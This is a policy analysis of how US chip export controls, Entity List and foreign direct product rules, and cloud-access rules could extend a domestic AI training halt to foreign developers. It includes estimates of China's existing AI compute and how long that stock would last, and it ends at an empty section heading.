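# Using US chip export controls and cloud access rules to extend a domestic AI halt abroad

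## What a domestic AI halt leaves running abroad

A domestic AI halt legally requires developers in one country to stop training AI models above a stated level of capability or computing power. The United States has never ordered one. A US halt would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and any other company training large models under US law, but not DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Mistral in Paris or the Technology Innovation Institute, the government research centre in Abu Dhabi that develops the Falcon models. Those foreign developers could continue for as long as they had the computing power, much of which comes from chips that US companies design.

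Export controls are laws that determine which goods may leave a country and who may receive them. To extend a domestic halt, they would have to stop AI training abroad as well. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and, since November 2026, some rentals of them to Chinese companies. It adopted those rules to stay ahead of China and to keep the chips out of military hands, neither of which requires anyone to stop training.

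### Why chips are the input to withhold

Training a model takes chips, electricity, data, working methods and people who know how to apply them. The chips supply compute, or computing power, which depends on their number, their speed and how long they run. Compute is the input a foreign government can most readily withhold. Chips are physical goods that have to be made, shipped and installed, and a frontier developer (a company training models at or near the most capable level) needs many thousands of them. Few firms can supply them. Nvidia and AMD design most of the advanced AI chips on open sale outside China, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

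Tarun Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic and worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, made the case for export controls in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He argued that the race to the frontier depends on power, talent and chips, and that the United States, together with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, has a large advantage in chipmaking. Anthropic competes with the companies such controls would hold back, so he is not a neutral source, but there is little dispute about which countries make the chipmaking equipment. He added that the advantage will last only until China can make the same things itself.

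The other inputs are much harder to stop. Nobody can withdraw a published method, and Hangzhou and Paris have their own engineers. Even unpublished know-how leaks through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gains part of its ability at lower cost. Three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

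A halt would by itself reduce this leak. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing US developers also slows Chinese ones, who would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That is true of the models a halt would prevent, but not of those already on sale. One of the group's proposals for enforcing a pause would keep those in wide use by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Anyone who wanted to copy the last model released before the halt could keep querying it.

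### Where halts stand in December 2026

Every pause in AI training so far has been short and voluntary. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. In a post on 30 November, it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for standards that would also bind its rivals (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). In the same post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

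The same day, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model (the first stage of training) from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then. In remarks that appear in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he argued that a six-week delay is substantial because US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

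Amodei is the most prominent advocate of slowing down, but he opposes a halt. His September essay asked democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and asked Washington to seek safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet WPXI reports that he also wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a law would be a domestic halt with a condition for lifting it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* describes a milder measure that he pairs with it, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a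 significantly more capable model may help to improve future ones.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They argued that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Its signatories want the ability to slow development but disagree about when to use it.

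President Trump has refused any slowdown. In mid-September he described calls for his administration to step in as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. After his summit with Xi Jinping later that month, he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put the US lead at a year at least, perhaps a year and a half (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Amodei sees a shorter lead. Both men speak of the lead as something to protect, but they draw opposite conclusions from it about how fast to move.

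Congress has passed no halt either. The closest bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident. It was still in committee in late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training it cost over $100 million in computing and sales of it to outside users brought its operator $500 million or more in the previous year. A model still in training has earned nothing, so the bill as introduced would not cover the training that a halt is meant to stop.

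Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to use their majorities from January. A Republican president can still veto what they pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI safety law uncertain, but forecasts that Congress may restrict chip exports before the new members arrive. Export controls could therefore tighten well before a domestic halt exists.

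The closest Washington has come to ordering a halt was an export control directive. On 12 June 2026 the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for all customers. This was the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive restricted the use of finished models but not training. Still, it arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and Anthropic announced its compliance the same day, which lends some support to the view of Lifland and colleagues that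 the government could make US developers pause now with hardly any preparation. Washington can reach developers abroad, however, only through what they buy.

### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces chip export controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. If the EAR control an item for a given destination, the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. BIS decides applications under a published review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. The review policy matters as much as the licence requirement because it can make the requirement a formality or effectively a ban.

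Whether a foreign buyer can get a controlled chip depends mostly on where the buyer is. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sort countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled advanced AI chips in October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the controls a year later. Under the 2023 rule, a controlled chip for Hangzhou needed a licence, which BIS presumed it would refuse. A chip for Abu Dhabi also needed a licence, because the United Arab Emirates belongs to another listed group, but BIS presumed it would approve. A Chinese company could not get this presumption of approval by setting up in Abu Dhabi, because it excludes any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters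 in Macau or a D:5 country. A French company in Paris could buy the chip without a licence.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, which the 2023 rule would have blocked.

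The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule complete the basic set of controls. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, usually refused, so BIS can restrict one company while others in the same country buy freely. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad, which matters because most of Nvidia's chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan and so aren't exported from the United States. Under this rule, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories run on US tools and design software, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Shenzhen needs a US licence. The rule works because TSMC depends on its American suppliers and customers, but BIS has far less influence over a Chinese factory selling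 to a Chinese buyer.

### Measuring chips

A rule on "advanced" chips needs a number, and the EAR use total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits the chip handles in each value. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

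989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by bit length puts arithmetic at different levels of precision on one scale. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly twice its 16-bit rate, and 1,979 × 8 is again about 15,800.

Analysts can use the same figure to add up a mixed collection of chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so 100,000 chips with a TPP of 7,900 each, about half the H100's, make about 50,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because it ignores memory and the links between chips. The H200, for example, counts as one H100-equivalent because it calculates no faster than the H100, even though it has more and faster memory.

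TPP also leaves out time, which matters a good deal for a halt because a developer short of chips can complete the same training run by taking longer. Ten thousand chips running for ten months perform as many operations as a hundred thousand running for one. Scarcity alone therefore does not cap what a developer can eventually train, although its patience and its hardware's reliability limit how long a run can last.

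### Three things a chip control can be for

The most familiar aim of chip export controls is to keep the US ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited this aim in 2023, pointing to the law under which it acts, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which ties national security to US leadership in science and technology. The controls meet this aim if China's developers stay behind, so the government can let some older chips through and tolerate some smuggling, provided that US developers get more and better chips. A domestic halt would remove that leeway, because China's developers would keep catching up even if the controls slowed them.

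Military denial is a narrower aim. BIS wrote in 2023 that it wanted to keep advanced chips from helping China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The concern is who uses the chip and for what. Civilian and military users can be hard to separate. Chhabra argued in the ChinaTalk interview that Chinese cloud companies already serve the country's security agencies and will obviously sell them AI as well. Even so, this aim gives Washington no reason to stop a French developer from training a better chatbot.

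A halt that reaches abroad has to stop foreign developers altogether, which is a far larger demand. It applies to developers in Paris as well as Hangzhou, and to medical as well as military models if they exceed the threshold. It also has to deal with chips that buyers already own. Leaks matter more too, because leaked chips accumulate and the halt fails once a foreign developer has enough compute for one training run above the threshold, however much more the Americans have. When a member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad, BIS replied that it intended its controls to be "as focused as possible". A halt would need nearly the broadest controls possible, and allied governments would have to accept that their own companies were among the targets.

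How officials judge the chip licences for China depends on their aim. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. An official who wants to protect the American lead might defend the approvals if American companies were getting better chips in greater numbers. An official worried about the Chinese military would object to the 150,000 for Tencent and the 75,000 for Alibaba, since the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. An official trying to extend a halt abroad would object to all 880,000, because they would leave a gap in the policy.

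A short halt may not require denying foreign developers all access to US chips and cloud computing. If US developers stopped for six months, controls that delayed foreign developers by six months would be enough. An open-ended halt would require controls that come close to preventing foreign development altogether.

### The routes to compute

A foreign developer can get compute in five ways. Closing one shifts demand to the others, so a halt has to address all five together.

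1. It can use its existing stock. A licence governs a shipment, and once the chips have arrived there is no shipment left for BIS to refuse.
2. It can buy directly from Nvidia, AMD or a distributor. The Chinese buyer needs a licence for a controlled chip. The French one does not, and a halt would have to change that.
3. It can rent. A cloud provider sells time on chips in its own data centre, in Malaysia or Virginia, and the developer trains its model over the internet without any chip crossing a border. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, which again leaves Paris and Abu Dhabi out. A halt could make this route wider, since US companies would own a great many chips on which they could no longer train, and would have every reason to rent them out.
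4. It can obtain smuggled chips. The official term is diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a user or country for which nobody had a licence. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped to supply restricted chips to China, and on 23 November Commerce put it and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.
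5. It can turn to chips made outside US control, above all in China. Licences for finished chips cannot touch this supply. Washington can only slow it further up the chain, by restricting the machines, parts and software that a chip factory needs, and for the most specialised machines that depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments as well.

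## Counting the chips foreign developers already have

Because licences cannot touch chips already delivered, anyone designing a halt has to begin by counting what foreign developers hold.

China has the largest stock of AI chips outside the United States, and the only one that analysts have tried to count in detail. Their totals for 2026 range from about 2.8 million to 6 million H100-equivalents. Some of that spread reflects growth during the year, but much comes from guesses about smuggling and rental, which leave few public records.

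### ChinaTalk's two counts

Aqib Zakaria published the most detailed public tally in April 2026, as the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He sorted chips by how Chinese companies got them, then converted each type to H100 equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

| Origin of the compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
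| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia and AMD sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation from known cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company shipment figures |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation from known data centres |

These add up to about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. (ChinaTalk has also rounded the total to 2.7 million.)

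Legal imports are the most certain part of the count, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies and report their sales. Counting cards can mislead badly, because some chips are much slower than others. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with the 2023 rule. Each has about 15% of the H100's speed, so together they make only 224,000 H100-equivalents. According to China AI Dispatch's *The harder half*, the market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards bought in China in 2025 alone, which is more than Zakaria's total for all years and routes.

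Zakaria had to estimate the numbers of smuggled and rented chips by simulation. He gave each unknown, such as the number of chips in a data centre, a range of plausible values, had a computer draw from those ranges 200,000 times, and took the median result. The estimates depend on the ranges he chose. His median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The rented figure also includes a multiplier for data centres that nobody has found yet.

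Nick Corvino came at the question from the other side in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He estimated the work that China's AI systems do and asked how many chips it would take. Serving users (inference) keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips in service are idle nearly half the time, so he divided by 55% to get 431,000 installed. He then added 128,000 for training, which he had worked out from DeepSeek's published figure for its V3 model and a guess at how many runs other developers make each year. That gave a minimum of about 560,000 chips. Finally he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, the rest being in transit, in reserve or between jobs:

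560,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

The match is weaker support than it seems, even though the two men did not compare notes until both had finished. The 20% is a guess, and the total would be 5.6 million at 10% or 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino also appears to count some idle time twice, since he applies the 20% to a figure he has already raised to allow for idle chips. The work actually running is about 271,000 H100-equivalents once training is averaged over the year, and dividing only that by 20% would give 1.4 million.

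Better support comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Its median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total near 2 million. That total appears to exclude rented chips. Zakaria's count without rented chips is 1.8 million, so the two nearly agree on how many chips China owned at the start of 2026, although he took many of his chip numbers from Epoch.

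### Why the rented share fell

In November 2026 ChinaTalk published results from a new model that put rented compute at about a fifth of China's supply, compared with more than a third in the April count. ChinaTalk now estimated about 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents, slightly more than before. That implies a total of about 6 million, so the rented share fell because the estimate of China's other compute more than doubled.

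Part of that is real growth, since Chinese chipmakers kept producing and Chinese companies kept buying, but part is probably a correction. By ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch's data, sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. If the rented pool was 1.2 million in November, it can hardly have been much above half a million in January, and Zakaria's April estimate of about a million was likely too high.

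The same model gives a different share for the compute that matters most to a halt. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips wired closely together, so ChinaTalk also counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Rented chips make up about a third of that smaller pool. The two shares fit together like this:

- All compute: 1.2 million rented out of about 6 million, which leaves 4.8 million that China owns.
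- Compute that can train frontier models: 1.2 million rented out of about 3.6 million, which leaves 2.4 million that China owns.

Nearly all the rented chips pass the test because they sit in large, modern data centres, while about half of the owned ones fail it. ChinaTalk asks readers to treat its numbers as illustrative, and the totals here were calculated from its rounded shares. The pattern is still plausible, because many of the owned chips are either H20s, which suit inference better than training, or Chinese chips whose rated speed overstates how useful they are. Zakaria credited Huawei's Ascend 910C with about 77% of an H100's speed, but ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates it as slightly worse for training than the H20, which has 15% of an H100's speed.

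Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) gives a best guess that Chinese companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pretrain large models. This may not last. Z.ai says it trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, mostly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Business Standard. In July the Chinese company Sugon exhibited what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls the country's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 cards. Each success of this kind would mean that more of the chips Chinese companies already own could train frontier models, without any new imports.

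An estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, falls between ChinaTalk's two totals. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews that cites the South China Morning Post, gives the estimate as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. Rented compute makes up 1 million of the first figure and 2.8 million of the second, so in this estimate the rented share rises from under a quarter to about a third. The remote access rule of November 2026 targets this growth in rented compute.

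China's own statistics offer a rough check. At the end of September the country had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. An exaflop is a million trillion operations a second. The total equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit operations. It should cover only machines inside China, and companies may not report smuggled chips. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a similar estimate by IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur, 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026.

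| Estimate | Date | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, chips | April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.0 million |
| ChinaTalk, workloads | April 2026 | 2.8 million | Not separate |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | 1.2 million |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | 2026 | 4.6 million | 1.0 million |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | About 2 million (implied) | Apparently left out |

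Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI later in the year, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. None of the April figures include these cards, which are normally used for games and design software and fall just below the speed at which US controls begin. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much training they could support.

### The US advantage is the wrong measure for a halt

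Much of the American debate depends on how large the US advantage in AI compute is. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought puts it at about nine to one. The Institute for Progress gives about sixteen to one for training compute. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group, a firm that studies the Chinese economy, projects six to one in 2027, or twelve to one if the United States enforces its controls on smuggling and rental and withdraws the H200 licences.

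These figures measure different things. Rhodium compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. A ratio based on ownership shows a much larger US lead. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. She adds that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could raise China's compute by over 60%, which would cut a lead of twenty to one to about twelve to one.

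Such ratios matter to a country trying to stay ahead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed in December 2025 to cap China's total AI compute at 10% of US capacity. This cap would not serve a halt, which sets an absolute threshold, because China's stock could grow as US capacity grew. The ratio is also much smaller between single companies. By Parrack's own figure, a leading US developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart.

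### What the existing chips could train

The size of a training run is the total number of operations it performs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. To see how long that would take on 100,000 H100s, start with the chip's speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that 40% of that speed goes into useful work (the utilisation):

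100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

Forty thousand H100s would finish the same run in a year.

The table applies the same arithmetic to several parts of what China would have left if it lost every rented chip. Its last column covers a run ten times larger, because Grok 4 is more than a year old and a halt "at today's scale" could mean a much higher threshold.

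| Chips in use | H100-equivalents | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ | Days for 5 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s that Nvidia sold to China legally | 116,000 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Corvino's estimate of chips in use for training | 128,000 | 115 | 1,150 |
| A tenth of the owned compute that can train frontier models | 240,000 | 60 | 600 |
| All of that owned compute | 2.4 million | 6 | 60 |

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rule, and Chinese companies legally bought about 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS closed that loophole in 2023. The chip calculates as fast as the H100, but its slower links to other chips would lower its utilisation. At 30% utilisation, those 116,000 chips could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about 170 days.

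That assumes someone could gather all the chips in one place, and no Chinese company is known to have done so. Corvino divided his training budget among five large developers, ten smaller ones and five state or military bodies, all of which need compute for experiments as well as final models. In its reply to Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, ChinaTalk objects that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American laboratory does, which is difficult while they compete so hard. They also need chips to serve their customers. The last row of the table is therefore not a forecast of what a company could do next month.

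But competition is a weak long-term barrier, since Beijing could order companies to share. China already has 52 computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa, though many presumably hold weaker domestic chips. For scale, ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, about half of what China would still own for frontier training.

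If a halt were set at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, chip controls would therefore fail to enforce it in China from the first day, because developers there could cross that threshold with chips they already own. Denying them more chips would only limit how many such models they trained and how far past the threshold they went. The controls would be more effective at ten times that threshold, because a developer would need 400,000 H100-equivalents for a full year, which only the largest companies or a pooled national effort could manage. A threshold defined by capability would be harder still to enforce, because each year better methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach the same capability.

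Losing rented chips would also affect some developers more than others. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is among the most dependent on data centres abroad, but a person familiar with its operations expects that losing access to all of them would slow its major model releases, not stop them (Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*).

### Stockpiles and buying rushes

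Chinese companies have had four years to learn that chips they can buy now may later be banned. DeepSeek built up a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect and was still training at home in November 2025, when Alibaba and ByteDance had moved their training to Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Those early purchases may no longer be enough. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded a year later that DeepSeek had developed its latest models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import. His analysis, posted on X, relies on traces in the models rather than shipping records.

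Buyers also rush to buy chips before particular rules take effect. Chinese companies ordered more than 1.3 million H20s shortly before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher US export controls on H20 chips were overdue* (2025). That source summarizes a talk-show interview, so the number should be treated with some caution, but it is nearly as many as Zakaria counts in all H20 sales to China. BIS moved to block the orders before Nvidia could fill them. Smugglers seem to have rushed too. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day that March, probably in preparation for the new rule (Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*).

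The largest companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, probably still hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The article also repeats a claim that many H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, and that Beijing could let them into the mainland gradually. Nobody has confirmed this, and US licensing records showed no H200 shipments to China by mid-May.

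Buyers can stockpile chip components as well as finished chips. An AI chip combines a processor, which starts as a piece of silicon called a die, with stacks of very fast memory. ChinaTalk reported in April that much of Huawei's production still depended on dies that TSMC had made before the controls tightened. Memory is scarcer than dies. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese factories supplied it for only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026, and the rest needed stockpiled or smuggled memory or slower substitutes. The stockpiled parts will become working chips after a halt begins, so a count of chips in data centres understates what China has already secured. The size of the remaining stockpiles is not public.

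An announced halt would cause a larger rush to buy chips than any of these. An act of Congress takes months to pass, and its text is public throughout. A foreign developer that bought too many chips would lose only some money, because it could use or resell the extras, while one that bought too few could be shut out of frontier training for as long as the halt lasted. Demand is already large. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, roughly as much compute as everything China rents, and BIS returned the applications without action.

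Chips would also become easier to buy abroad at the same time. As 80,000 Hours points out, American companies are currently so short of chips that any chip not sold to China goes to another buyer, usually in the United States. A halt on training would weaken that demand, and Nvidia would look for customers elsewhere. Foreign companies, such as one in Paris, could place orders as soon as the bill became public.

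Although developers cannot stockpile rented computing time, they can keep the models they train with it. Under the remote access rule, some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue. Their tenants have a strong incentive to train as much as they can before then. The H20 case suggests a partial remedy: writing rules that take effect when published and apply to orders not yet delivered.

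### How long the stock would last

Chips wear out, but none of the estimates here subtracts those that have failed. Zakaria acknowledges this about his own count, which still includes A100s that Chinese companies bought from 2020 onwards. There is very little published evidence on how quickly AI chips fail in Chinese data centres. Smuggled chips may fare worst, because Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, although Chinese engineers may be able to make many repairs themselves.

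If, for illustration, a tenth of the chips failed each year and none were replaced, the 2.4 million H100-equivalents that China owns for frontier training would fall to about 1.75 million after three years and 1.4 million after five. If a fifth failed each year, they would fall to 1.2 million and 0.8 million. All of these totals are far more than a training run on the scale of Grok 4 requires, so a halt cannot rely on chip failures alone.

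Owners normally replace chips long before they fail, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and rivals are buying them. Controls that cut off new chips would keep the old ones in service. The halt would also preserve the old chips' value, since an H800 becomes obsolete for frontier training because the frontier advances, and a halt would stop that advance.

### Europe and the Gulf

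No comparable count exists for developers in Europe or the Gulf. A French company's purchases create no licensing record. Commerce could add up sales to the United Arab Emirates from its licensing records, but the total might include chips that belong to American cloud companies or serve American customers.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, and clusters of about a gigawatt planned in France and Portugal. An H100 draws 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so a gigawatt would power about 700,000 H100s. The UAE's plans alone would support about 3.5 million, roughly equal to all the compute China can now use for frontier training. Most of this capacity has not been built, and according to the forecast, large projects outside the United States and Europe are more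 likely to fall through. The United States therefore has more time to act on these projects than it has in China, provided it is willing to refuse chips to countries it currently treats as partners.

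## Stopping direct chip sales to Chinese companies

A direct sale, in which Nvidia or AMD ships chips to a Chinese buyer, is the route to new compute over which Washington has the most control. In December 2026 the treatment of such a sale depends mainly on how fast the chip is:

- The slowest chips need no licence.
- Chips above the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023 need one. If they also fall below a set of higher limits from January 2026, and the seller meets certain conditions, officials decide each application case by case.
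- For anything faster, BIS presumes that it will refuse.

A halt would require BIS to refuse the middle group as well. BIS would probably also have to lower the threshold for controls, because Nvidia has twice designed chips to fall just below it.

### Chips built to fit under the line

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia avoided the controls by slowing the links to 400 GB/s without changing processing performance, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

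Slower links leave the chips in a large cluster waiting for each other's results. Good engineers can hide much of the delay by having chips calculate while data is in transit, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the thresholds, dropping the link test and relying on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a manufacturer could divide a powerful processor into several small ones, each with a low TPP, for the buyer to connect. The new rule controlled every data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also controlled those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 if their density was at least 1.6, and those with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if their density was at least 3.2.

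Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 814 square millimetres of silicon:

296 × 8 = 2,368 (TPP)

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9 (performance density)

The H20 scored 32 points below the 2,400 mark, and its density was under the limit for chips in that lower band. The 2023 rule also set no limit on memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. This makes the H20 good at serving users, because a chatbot writes its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each piece. Memory therefore often limits the chatbot's speed more than arithmetic does.

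| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips, GB/s | Memory speed, GB/s | How it escaped control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | It did not |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Slower links (2022 rule) |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | It did not |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Slower links (2022 rule) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Slower arithmetic (2023 rule) |

Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 around the export rules. BIS took a year to close the gap that allowed H800 sales, and a year and a half to act on the H20. In that time, Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. Together these amount to some 340,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly three-quarters of the compute that China imported legally, according to ChinaTalk's April count.

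### The H20 ban and its reversal

Without writing a new rule, BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory or link speeds. Such an order binds only the company that receives it, but it takes effect at once and gives buyers no notice. In a halt, it would be the quickest way to restrict a chip that falls below the published thresholds.

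The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had promised it licences. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. On 18 July the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask how he would keep the chips from helping the Chinese military.

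Few sales followed. The H20 brought in only about $50 million in Nvidia's third quarter that year (Asianet Newsable, *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*). By then Beijing had barred Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, to favour domestic ones (Asia Financial, *ByteDance, Alibaba 'Looking to Place Big Orders' For Nvidia's H200*). Alibaba and ByteDance had also found an alternative to buying the chips, moving more of their training after the April ban to data centres rented from non-Chinese operators (Jacobs, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*).

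### The January 2026 rule

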